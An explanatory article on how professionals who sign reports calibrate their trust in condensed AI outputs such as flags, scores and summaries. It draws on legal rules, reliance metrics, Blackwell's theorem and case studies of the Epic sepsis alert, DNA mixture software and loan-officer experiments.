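# Calibrating trust in condensed AI results: how flags, scores and summaries affect the professional who signs

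## What a signature attests and what calibrated trust means

Many documents take effect only when a qualified person signs them. Radiologists sign scan reports, lawyers sign court filings, auditors sign opinions on accounts, and engineers sign inspection certificates. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work behind those signatures, and their results often reach the signer as a flag, a score or a short summary of a long file. A *condensed output* is an automated result like these, which gives a conclusion in place of the evidence for it. The *signing professional* is the person who approves the document under their own name and answers for it. *Trust calibration* is the match between that person's trust in the system and what the system can do. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s, at first with decision aids and industrial control systems.

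For example, an engineer might have to certify the welds on a pressure vessel. A contractor has scanned every weld with ultrasound, and software has read the scans. The engineer receives only one line for each weld, such as "Weld 114: accept." The scans are on the contractor's server, but each would take about ten minutes to open and read, there are two hundred welds, and the certificate is due today. The engineer knows that the software is generally good, but can't tell from that line whether it read weld 114 correctly.

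### What the signer commits to

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion, and the court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By presenting the paper, the lawyer certifies, among other things, that it has no improper purpose and that its factual claims have, or will probably have, evidentiary support. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge and belief, formed after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A Rule 11 signature therefore attests that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry, but does not guarantee that the filing is correct.

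The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991) that the standard of inquiry is objective, even for a client who signs. On that reading, a sincere belief that the software was right would not be enough; a court would look at what a reasonable person would have checked. The wording of Rule 11 does not specify how much checking a one-line AI result needs. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, observes that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what signing means, although breaches of the rule can bring sanctions.

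In medicine, the obligation comes with the licence. In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the bodies that regulate US physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Its principles include responsible use and accountability, and under it, physicians answer for their use of AI tools. The policy is not binding, but it still matters, as a note on the legal site JD Supra pointed out, because the boards behind it have the authority to regulate physicians who use AI in practice.

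The European Union's AI Act places a duty earlier, on the design of the system. Article 14 requires that a high-risk system allow the people who oversee it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, which the article mentions by name. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Experimenters have found it in professionals as well as lay people. The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

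These rules all assume that the signer can judge the particular result in front of them. When the output is condensed, their ability to do so depends on how much of the evidence it still includes.

### Flags, scores and summaries

"Weld 114: accept" is a *flag*. The software has probably computed a continuous score, say a 4% chance of a crack, and compared it with a *threshold*, the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. If the threshold was 5%, weld 114 only just passed, but it got the same flag as a weld with a 0.1% chance of a crack would have.

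A *score* would have kept the 4%. A *category* ("low", "moderate", "high") keeps less than the number but more than the flag. Replacing a detailed signal with fewer categories is called *coarsening*. A *written summary* differs because no fixed rule determines what it leaves out. A paragraph on the condition of the whole vessel might not mention weld 114, which is an *omission*. It might also contain a statement that none of the scans supports, which is an *unsupported addition*. A flag can be wrong, but it cannot contain invented details.

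A few statistical terms describe how good a flag or a score is. Suppose that 20 welds in a batch of 1,000 have cracks.

- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 2%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, so a system with 90% sensitivity flags 18 of the 20 cracked welds.
- *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that the system leaves alone, so at 95% specificity it passes 931 of the 980 sound welds and wrongly flags the other 49.
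- *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 18 out of 67, or about 27%.
- A *calibrated score* matches observed frequency: of the welds given a 70% chance of a crack, about 70% turn out to have one.

In this field, "calibrated" can describe a score or a person's trust in it. A score's calibration is a property of the software, and anyone with enough scans and opened-up welds can verify it without consulting engineers. Calibrated trust is a relation between a person and the software, and an engineer can distrust a perfectly calibrated score or place great trust in a poorly calibrated one.

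### Misuse, disuse and the resolution of trust

The standard terms for miscalibrated trust come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. The review traces much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases ignored the base rate. In the weld example, the system has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, yet an engineer who opens every flagged scan finds nothing wrong in nearly three out of four, and may well stop opening them.

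Parasuraman and Riley also define *abuse*, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who still work on it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. It matters when assigning blame, because a signer who ignores flags may be responding to a threshold that someone else chose badly.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with one case of too much trust and one of too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning automated navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and then ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who signs faces both. The engineer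 does not know whether weld 114 is sound and will be held responsible if it isn't.

Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches capability. They also want trust to vary with capability, and they call the degree to which it does so *resolution*. Resolution is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. *Specificity* (unrelated to the statistical term above) concerns what the trust attaches to. Trust with high functional specificity tracks the system's separate functions, so the engineer might trust the software on straight seams but doubt it on the awkward joints around a nozzle. Trust with high temporal specificity tracks changes from one moment to the next, such as noisy scans on a morning when the ultrasound probe makes poor contact.

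An engineer can therefore correctly judge the software's overall accuracy and still be of little use as a check on it. If the software is right 80% of the time and the engineer believes exactly that, trust matches capability. But that belief doesn't help the engineer identify the cases the software got wrong, which is the main purpose of the signature.

People seem partly able to match their trust to a system's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 experimental papers and found that users can generally tell reliable systems from unreliable ones. Some of the studies, however, found too much trust in poor systems and too little in good ones, which is what poor resolution would produce. Past performance also affects trust. In one experiment, people perceived a system that had dropped from perfect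 performance to 80% as less reliable than one that had been at 80% all along. In another, a single inaccurate system lowered trust in similar but unconnected systems.

Lee and See list three kinds of information on which trust can be based: performance (what the automation does and how well it has done it), process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). "Weld 114: accept" gives almost no information of any of these kinds, which is part of the difficulty. The engineer has to learn the tool's track record and how it works from other sources, and the line doesn't help apply that knowledge to weld 114.

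### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is what a person does with a result, whether accepting, changing or rejecting it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time affect how trust, an attitude, translates into reliance, a behaviour. An engineer with two hundred welds to review in one afternoon may accept every result while trusting the software little.

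People's reported trust in an AI can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people recruited online judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with an AI prediction to help, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. The correlation between reported trust and how often a person agreed with the AI was 0.25, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants who rated their knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the AI but relied on it as much as the others did.

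The participants were lay people making imaginary decisions with simulated advice, so the exact figure may not carry over to professionals. The divergence predates current AI. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, recount a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Lee and See report a stranger result from 1993. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while people who scored low caught 18.7%. A hospital or law firm that surveys its staff about their confidence in a tool will learn much more about morale than about which results they accept without checking.

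### Counting appropriate reliance

*Appropriate reliance* means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, case by case. The usual measure is a two-by-two count of whether the AI was right and whether the person followed it. Following a wrong result is *over-reliance*, and overriding a right one is *under-reliance*.

Suppose two engineers each review the same 100 welds, this time with the scans open, and each engineer's first reading differs from the software's on every weld. The software is right on 80 of the welds. It is right on 75 of the 80 with clean scans, but on only 5 of the 20 with noisy scans. Engineer A follows the software on clean scans and overrides it on noisy ones. Engineer B has a general sense that the software is right about four times in five and follows it about that often, whatever the scan looks like.

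| | AI right, follows | AI right, overrides (under-reliance) | AI wrong, follows (over-reliance) | AI wrong, overrides | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 80% | 90 |
| Engineer B | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 68 |
| Someone who always follows | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80 |

A manager who looked only at acceptance rates could not tell A from B, yet A gets ten more decisions right than the software alone, and B gets twelve fewer. B's trust matches the software's accuracy exactly but lacks resolution.

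The experiment by Spillner and colleagues contains a milder version of B. Their simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73%. Participants accepted 73% of its suggestions, and 73% of their final answers were correct, the same score they would have got by accepting everything. Given those averages, they must have followed a little over four fifths of the right suggestions and about half of the wrong ones. So they could partly tell the two apart, but they lost as many correct answers by rejecting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

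The two-by-two count judges each decision by how it turned out, a weakness that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) try to fix in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Engineer A's five cases of over-reliance in the table were all on clean scans, where nothing visible suggested a mistake and following the software was the best decision available. The count can also be misleading about whether someone should follow the software more or less. B followed 16 of the 20 wrong results, which looks like severe over-reliance, but B would have scored higher by following the software more often. Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published studies where teams do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have followed it more, yet the researchers attribute most of the loss to people accepting its errors.

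Their remedy is to define reliance only over cases of disagreement. If *y*<sup>AI</sup> is the AI's recommendation, *y*<sup>H</sup> the person's own prior judgement and *a* the final decision, the reliance level is

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*<sup>AI</sup> | *y*<sup>AI</sup> ≠ *y*<sup>H</sup>],

the probability that the person goes with the AI given that the two differ. When they agree there is nothing to measure, because agreement might only mean that both saw the same crack. Guo and colleagues then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly. The ideal decision-maker's score is the benchmark. The baseline is the better of two blunt policies, always following the AI or always following oneself. Any shortfall from the benchmark splits into two parts: *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*,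 from following it in the wrong cases.

For the welds, counting one point per correct decision, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 90, so good judgement can add at most 10 points. The ideal decision-maker follows the software 80% of the time, as A and B both do, and neither engineer has any reliance loss. B's discrimination loss is 22 points, more than twice what there was to gain. (One point per decision treats a missed crack and a needless repair as equally bad. The framework allows any other scoring, and for a pressure vessel one would want it.)

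If the engineers now get only the one-line results, without the scans, neither can see which scans were noisy, so A has no basis for overriding those twenty. The best remaining policy is to accept everything, which gives 80 correct decisions. The appropriate level of reliance has risen from 80% to 100%, although the software is the same. A's skill no longer makes a difference, and A signs 20 wrong results.

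### How researchers measure calibration

The research on trust calibration gives less guidance here than its size suggests. Mehrotra and colleagues found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that writers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. One early study defined trust calibration as the relation between a system's reliability and the user's reliance, which leaves out trust.

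In the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common way to measure calibration was to test whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. This measure is relative, so people pass if they rate a 90%-reliable system at six out of seven and a 60%-reliable one at five, but the test can't show whether five is far too much trust for a system that fails on four cases in ten. Other studies correlated trust with reliability, which is closer to the definition but can give good scores to people who overreact to every change. Only 18 of the 96 papers compared behaviour with an ideal level of reliance, which can show over-reliance directly. Even then, the over-reliance may have little to do with trust, since people also hand work to a machine because they are busy.

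The choice of participants also limits what the survey can show about professionals who sign. Of its laboratory studies, 29 explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts. Some gave untrained people tasks that require training, such as screening baggage. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two papers from medicine. They had excluded various other health papers because these tried to raise users' trust without relating it to how good the system was.

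## What is lost when a score becomes a flag

Engineer A could correct the weld software only because A could see which scans were noisy. The one-line results omitted that information and several other things a reviewer might have used. Most of these were already lost by the time the software produced its score, and the threshold then removed one more. An engineer who asks the contractor for the scores behind the flags will therefore recover only part of what is missing.

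### From the input to the flag

The software starts from an *input*, such as the ultrasound recording of one weld. A model reduces the recording to a score, and the threshold reduces the score to a flag.

The score usually doesn't show how good the input was. A 4% from a clean scan looks the same as a 4% from a scan in which the probe lost contact for half the seam. Hospitals have a similar problem. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, also sells a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the current version cannot predict accurately in the first hour of a visit unless a blood count is available. On Epic's advice, they discarded those early scores, which removed between 9.8% and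 30.1% of the sepsis cases at the four health systems they studied.

The score also doesn't show whether the case resembles the ones the model was trained on. A model trained on straight seams in carbon steel will still produce a number for a curved joint in another alloy. Five radiology societies warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), that an AI system is more likely to be biased when its training data do not represent the patients it is used on, and that differences between scanners can add to the bias. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A mismatch with the training data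 could explain this, though sepsis may simply be harder to predict in such patients.

The doctor may also not know which finding drove the score. As Brady and colleagues point out, radiologists often have little or no insight into how a deep-learning system reached its conclusion. Knowing what drove a score matters even with simpler models. The first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, so a high score might partly reflect that a doctor already suspected an infection. A doctor who knew this about a particular score would discount it.

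Only the last step, converting the score to a flag, discards the score's distance from the threshold, which is why weld 114 looked the same as a much safer weld.

### One flag, two very different chances

Suppose a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. It correctly flags 90 of the positive cases and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 negative ones. Its positive predictive value is therefore 8.3% (90 of 1,080 flags).

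Now suppose that 100 of the flagged cases have very high scores and that 60 of these are true. The other 980 lie near the threshold, and 30 of them are true. The signer sees the same flag whether the chance that a case is true is 60% or 3%. A signer who has learned from experience that about one flag in twelve is real is right on average, but that figure is far too low for the 100 high-scoring cases and too high for the other 980.

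The predictive value also depends on the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, then

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If the base rate rises from 1% to 10% and the system stays the same, there are now 1,000 positive cases and 9,000 negative ones. The system flags 900 of the positive cases and 900 of the negative cases, so the predictive value rises to 50%.

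The reason is easier to see in odds. A flag is nine times as likely for a positive case (90%) as for a negative one (10%). It therefore multiplies the odds that a case is positive by nine, a factor called the *likelihood ratio*. At a base rate of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 11, and at a base rate of 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become even. The table below assumes that positive and negative cases each keep the same spread of scores at both base rates.

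| Group | Cases at 1% base rate | True | Chance | Cases at 10% base rate | True | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high score | 100 | 60 | 60% | 636 | 600 | 94% |
| Near the threshold | 980 | 30 | 3% | 1,164 | 300 | 26% |
| All flagged | 1,080 | 90 | 8.3% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| Not flagged | 8,920 | 10 | 0.1% | 8,200 | 100 | 1.2% |

A flag near the threshold at the higher base rate is therefore about three times as likely to be correct as the average flag at the lower base rate. Signers who move from a specialist clinic to a general screening programme would need to relearn what a flag means, even if the software is the same.

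### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about what such reductions cost. Let *Y* be the true state of the case (cracked or sound) and *S* a signal about it, such as a score. A second signal *S′* is a *garbling* of *S* if someone could produce it from *S* alone, with or without added noise, and without looking at *Y* again. In notation,

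P(*s′* | *y*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *g*(*s′* | *s*) P(*s* | *y*),

where *g*(*s′* | *s*) is the chance of turning *s* into *s′* and does not depend on *y*. A flag is a garbling of a score with no noise at all, since the score and the threshold fully determine it.

The value of a signal is the most that it can improve a decision. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, write it as

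*v*(*S*) = *L*<sub>0</sub> − min<sub>*δ*</sub> E[*L*(*Y*, *δ*(*S*))],

where *L* is the loss from a decision, *δ* is a rule for acting on the signal, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the lowest expected loss without any signal. Blackwell's theorem says that if *S′* is a garbling of *S*, then *v*(*S′*) ≤ *v*(*S*), whatever the losses are. In plain words, a garbled signal cannot be worth more to a rational user than the signal it came from. The reason is that anyone who has the score can always work out the flag and act on that, so having the score can't leave them worse off. (The harder half of the theorem runs the other way: if one signal is never worth more than another in any decision, it must be a garbling of it.)

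Suppose that acting on a true positive gains 1 point and acting on a false positive loses 1/19. Acting is then worthwhile when the chance of a true positive is above 5%, the point at which the expected gain (0.05 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.95 × 1/19). At a base rate of 1%, a person with no signal should never act and gets zero. A flagged case has an 8.3% chance of being a true positive, so a person who sees only the flag should act on every flagged case, which yields 90 − 990/19 = 37.9. A person who sees the scores should act only on the 100 very high ones, which yields 60 − 40/19 = 57.9. The 20-point difference is the net loss from acting on the 980 cases near the threshold.

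Replacing scores with a flag loses value only when the scores would change a decision. At a base rate of 10%, even the near-threshold cases have a 26% chance of being true, so a person with the scores would still act on every flagged case, and the flag is worth as much as the scores. At the 1% base rate, raising the threshold so that the system flags only the 100 very high scores would also make the flag worth the full 57.9.

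But that threshold suits only people who weigh false positives this way. A second signer might consider a false positive 1/49 as harmful as a true positive is beneficial, so that acting is worthwhile above a 2% probability. For this person, acting on all 1,080 original flags is worth 69.8, while acting on the 100 high scores is worth only 59.2. No single threshold serves both signers, but the score would let each set their own.

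Guo and colleagues apply the same theorem to explanations. An explanation computed from the case and the AI's recommendation is a garbling of the two, so it can't change what an ideal decision-maker who already has both would do. But the score would be new information to a signer who has only a flag.

"Rational" is a strong condition here, because the user must know what each signal implies and combine it correctly with everything else they know. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats the AI's result as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person has already weighed. For example, a doctor who notices a fever and then sees a score that is high because of the fever counts the fever twice. In the model, an informative signal can make such a person's decisions worse. In some experiments, covered in the next section, people did decide better with a coarser result. Blackwell's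 theorem limits how useful a flag can be at best, but it doesn't predict how people will use a score.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, about 7%.

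With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It caught the other 843, so 12% of its alerts were correct (the positive predictive value). The likelihood ratio is about two, compared with nine in the worked example, so an alert did not quite double a patient's prior probability of sepsis.

Researchers often summarise a score with the *area under the curve*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. Karandeep Singh, a member of that team, explained the gap in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics.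 The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. The Michigan team left out scores produced after clinicians had intervened.

An alert's value to a signer depends on what it adds to their own knowledge. Amin and colleagues write this as *v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*), the value of the AI's signal *A* and the human's information *H* together, minus the value of the human's information alone. A rough counterpart in the Michigan study is the 183 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (7%) whom the model identified and who had not received timely antibiotics. For most of the others, the model either raised no alert or raised one for a patient staff were already treating.

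Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false positives, Healthcare Innovation reported in 2021. That is a fair objection to the 12% figure. But a higher threshold could only have increased the share of cases the alert missed, which was already 67%, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

These figures no longer apply to hospitals that have switched to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they set the threshold at each site to catch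 60% of sepsis cases, the predictive value was 13% to 26% for the new version, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new alerts were already in use, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. However, sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

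The model has become much better, but roughly three quarters or more of the patients it flags still don't develop sepsis. A flagged patient has a 13% to 26% chance of developing it at some point in the hospital stay. The chance that a score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours was only 2% to 4%. A nurse sees the same alert when deciding whether to watch a patient closely this week as when deciding whether to call a doctor now.

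Specificity also varied among the four sites, so a hospital can't estimate its own predictive value by combining its base rate with another hospital's specificity. Alerts had a lower predictive value at Michigan than at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland (13% against 20%), even though Michigan had more sepsis (4.1% against 1.8% of the visits in the analysis). The higher base rate alone would have raised Michigan's predictive value, but its specificity was only 83%, compared with 96% at MetroHealth.

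### Two programs and one DNA sample

In forensic DNA analysis, a threshold can take effect before the model has computed anything. When several people have handled an object, their DNA mixes, and software estimates how well one person's profile explains the mixture. The result is again a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the person contributed, divided by the probability if they did not.

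Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, describes a US federal case in which two programs analysed the same evidence, a plastic bag that had contained drugs. Both results favoured the defendant not having contributed DNA, but STRmix gave a ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Someone who started from even odds would put the chance that the defendant's DNA was on the bag at 4% after the first result and at less than one in a million after the second. If both laboratories had reported only "supports exclusion", the results would have looked identical.

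Thompson went through the *loci*, the places in the genome that the test reads, one at a time. He traced the difference to modelling choices, estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, an ad hoc procedure in TrueAllele, and the *analytic threshold*, the height a peak in the signal must reach before the analyst counts it. The threshold for STRmix was 40 relative fluorescence units (rfu).

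Both developers replied. In a *Commentary on* Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) attributed the difference to the input. TrueAllele, made by Perlin's employer, Cybergenetics, had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. They reran STRmix at thresholds from 0 to 90 rfu. At 90 rfu it gave a likelihood ratio of one in 3.35 for the defendant having contributed, and at 10 rfu it gave one in 4.8 million, close to TrueAllele's figure. They concluded that more data yielded more information, but the strongest result, one in 30.5 million, came at 20 rfu, and the 16 additional peaks at 10 rfu weakened it.

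The STRmix group replied in a letter, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023). They agree that the inputs differed and are not surprised that the outputs did too. In their own rerun at 25 rfu, STRmix gave about one in 125,000 and TrueAllele about one in 1.7 million. They also put the original STRmix ratio at 0.11, or about one in nine, whereas Thompson gives one in 24. The analyst had reported only the lower bound of a range, which may explain the discrepancy.

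They reject the idea that the lower threshold was therefore better. Faint peaks can be artefacts, and a leftover artefact is the largest input error they have seen with STRmix. Blackwell's theorem doesn't settle this dispute. Cutting off the faint peaks is a garbling, so an ideal analyst would lose nothing by keeping them, but a program with an imperfect model of noise might well do better without them. Kalafut and colleagues add that agreement between two programs doesn't make either of them right, just as one can't tell from two differing weather forecasts which forecaster to believe. Judging the programs requires their track records on samples whose contributors are known, and Thompson also calls for more testing of this kind.

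A gap this wide is probably not typical. The review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and a third program, EuroForMix, generally gave ratios within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. The sample on the bag contained very little DNA, and thresholds matter most for such samples. The case did not go to trial because the prosecutor dropped the more serious charge and the defendant accepted a plea agreement.

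### Who chooses the threshold

Kalafut and colleagues say that the laboratory set the 40 rfu cut-off long before the analysis, when it validated the instrument that measures the peaks, and that Thompson was wrong to call it the analyst's decision. Analysts follow a standard procedure and can depart from it only for specific, documented reasons. The person who signs a DNA report may therefore have had no say in a cut-off that could change the result from one in three to one in several million.

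In hospitals, too, the doctor who receives an alert often has no part in choosing its threshold, which is settled between the vendor and a hospital committee. Epic recommends a value, but a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that each organisation chooses the score at which alerts appear. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two county emergency departments that used the recommended threshold of 6, the same as in Michigan. Alerts appeared on 4.9% of visits there, against 18% of hospitalisations in Michigan.

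Epic's spokesperson was responding to a 2023 study that found the alerts came late. Epic said the researchers had used a higher threshold than most of its customers do. Two years earlier, it had said that Michigan's threshold was too low. Both replies may be correct, since a low threshold produces false alarms and a high one produces late or missing alerts. If so, a claim about how well an alert performs means little without the threshold, which the alert normally doesn't display.

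There are ordinary reasons why a signer does not know the threshold. Someone set it when the system was installed, and it sits in a configuration file or validation report that signers have no reason to read. It may also reflect factors that have little to do with the case, such as how many alerts the night staff can handle. Even a threshold that a doctor remembers can go out of date or not apply at another hospital. In the 2026 study, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With those settings, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

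Kalafut and colleagues warn against rerunning an analysis at different thresholds and then choosing among the results, which they call "LR shopping". An engineer who could lower the threshold for weld 114 with the certificate due that afternoon would face the same temptation. That is a good reason to stop signers from changing the threshold case by case, but not to withhold the threshold or the score from them. Some systems use two thresholds and send cases that fall between them to a person for fuller review.

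## Flag, colour band or probability: how finely to report a result

Showing the score behind a flag gives users more detail but doesn't always improve their decisions. By Blackwell's theorem, the extra detail can't hurt a perfectly rational user, who can ignore it, but real users may do worse with it. In one experiment, loan specialists made more correct decisions with a flag set at a well-chosen threshold than with the exact probability. In another, people checking facts did as well with three levels as with the exact probability. How much detail helps seems to depend mainly on whether the person has relevant information that the software lacks, and on how well they combine it with the software's result.

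### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm is a flag, and many of its alerts are false. In 1988 the psychologists Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the *likelihood alarm display*, which grades each alert by how probable the danger is. Participants worked on a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of trouble. A simulated monitoring system checked the same numbers and showed the grade of each alert by colour or by the wording of a synthetic voice. The system could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded alerts helped people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload.

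Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded and binary alarms in 2014, again with a second task competing for attention. People trusted the graded alarm more, complied with it more often and did better on both tasks. With either alarm, participants made better decisions about alerts when they could check them against the raw data. Checking worsened their performance on the other task when the alarm was binary, but not when it was graded, presumably because the grades helped them see which alerts were worth checking.

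An engineer with two hundred welds to check in one afternoon is in a similar position, and more detail seems better for deciding where to look. But these experiments mostly test that kind of decision. A loan officer who has already read an application and then sees an AI score has to combine two opinions about the same case, which people often do badly.

### A flag that beat the probability

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, recruited 149 US loan officers, underwriters and loan processors with an average of 12 years in the field. Their decisions were hypothetical, but the applications were real ones from the lender Home Credit, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Participants earned ten cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not.

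After ten practice cases, everyone made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. They always saw a simplified version of the application, with the applicant's income, age, time in the current job, credit scores and the size of the loan. One condition showed nothing else, another added the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment, and the other three added only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

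Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted in advance that the 50% flag would do best. Suppose that approving a good loan gains *c*<sub>TP</sub> compared with refusing it, and that approving a bad one loses *c*<sub>FP</sub>. Someone who knew only the AI's probability *p* should approve when *p* × *c*<sub>TP</sub> is at least (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>FP</sub>, that is, when

*p* ≥ *c*<sub>FP</sub> / (*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>TP</sub>).

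Both kinds of error cost the participants ten cents, so the threshold is 50%. This threshold does not take into account the person's own view of the application. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that it is still close to the best choice if moving it slightly does not change who follows the flag, and if the people who follow the flag are not reading an unusual set of cases.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
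|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The exact probability | 69.8% |
| A flag at 30% | 68.8% |
| A flag at 50% | 73.8% |
| A flag at 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% flag beat the exact probability by 4 percentage points and unaided judgement by 6. Each application took 43 seconds with the flag, about three seconds less than with the probability. The exact probability did not clearly help, since its 2-point lead over unaided judgement could easily be chance.

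The direction of the 4-point advantage over the probability is reasonably secure, but its size is fairly uncertain. The standard error is 1.7 points, which gives a 95% interval from under 1 point to more than 7. The specialists also saw different applications in different conditions, and when Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for how hard each application was, the advantage shrank to 2.9 points.

The flags at 30% and 70% did about as badly as no AI, so a bank that replaced its scores with a flag at a round number might gain nothing. Letting the specialists choose the threshold might not help either. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them where they wanted it, their answers tended to be above 50%.

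### How pooling can correct a bad habit

A small example shows how people can decide better after losing information. A loan officer reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 25%. The AI puts it at 70%. Suppose half of all applicants repay, the AI's score is calibrated, and the AI has already taken into account everything the officer read. The right figure is then 70%, and the officer should approve.

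Instead, the officer treats the two estimates as independent and multiplies their odds, 1 to 3 and 7 to 3. The result is 7 to 9, or about 44%, so the officer refuses. This double counting, which the doctor also did with the fever, is called *correlation neglect*.

Now suppose the bank replaces the score with a flag at 50%, and that half of the flagged applicants score 70% and half score 90%. A flag then means 80% on average, or odds of 4 to 1. The same officer, making the same mistake, multiplies 1 to 3 by 4 to 1, gets 4 to 3 (57%), and approves. Because the flag groups weaker cases with stronger ones, it corrects the decision on applicants who score 70%. The officer would have approved those who score 90% anyway.

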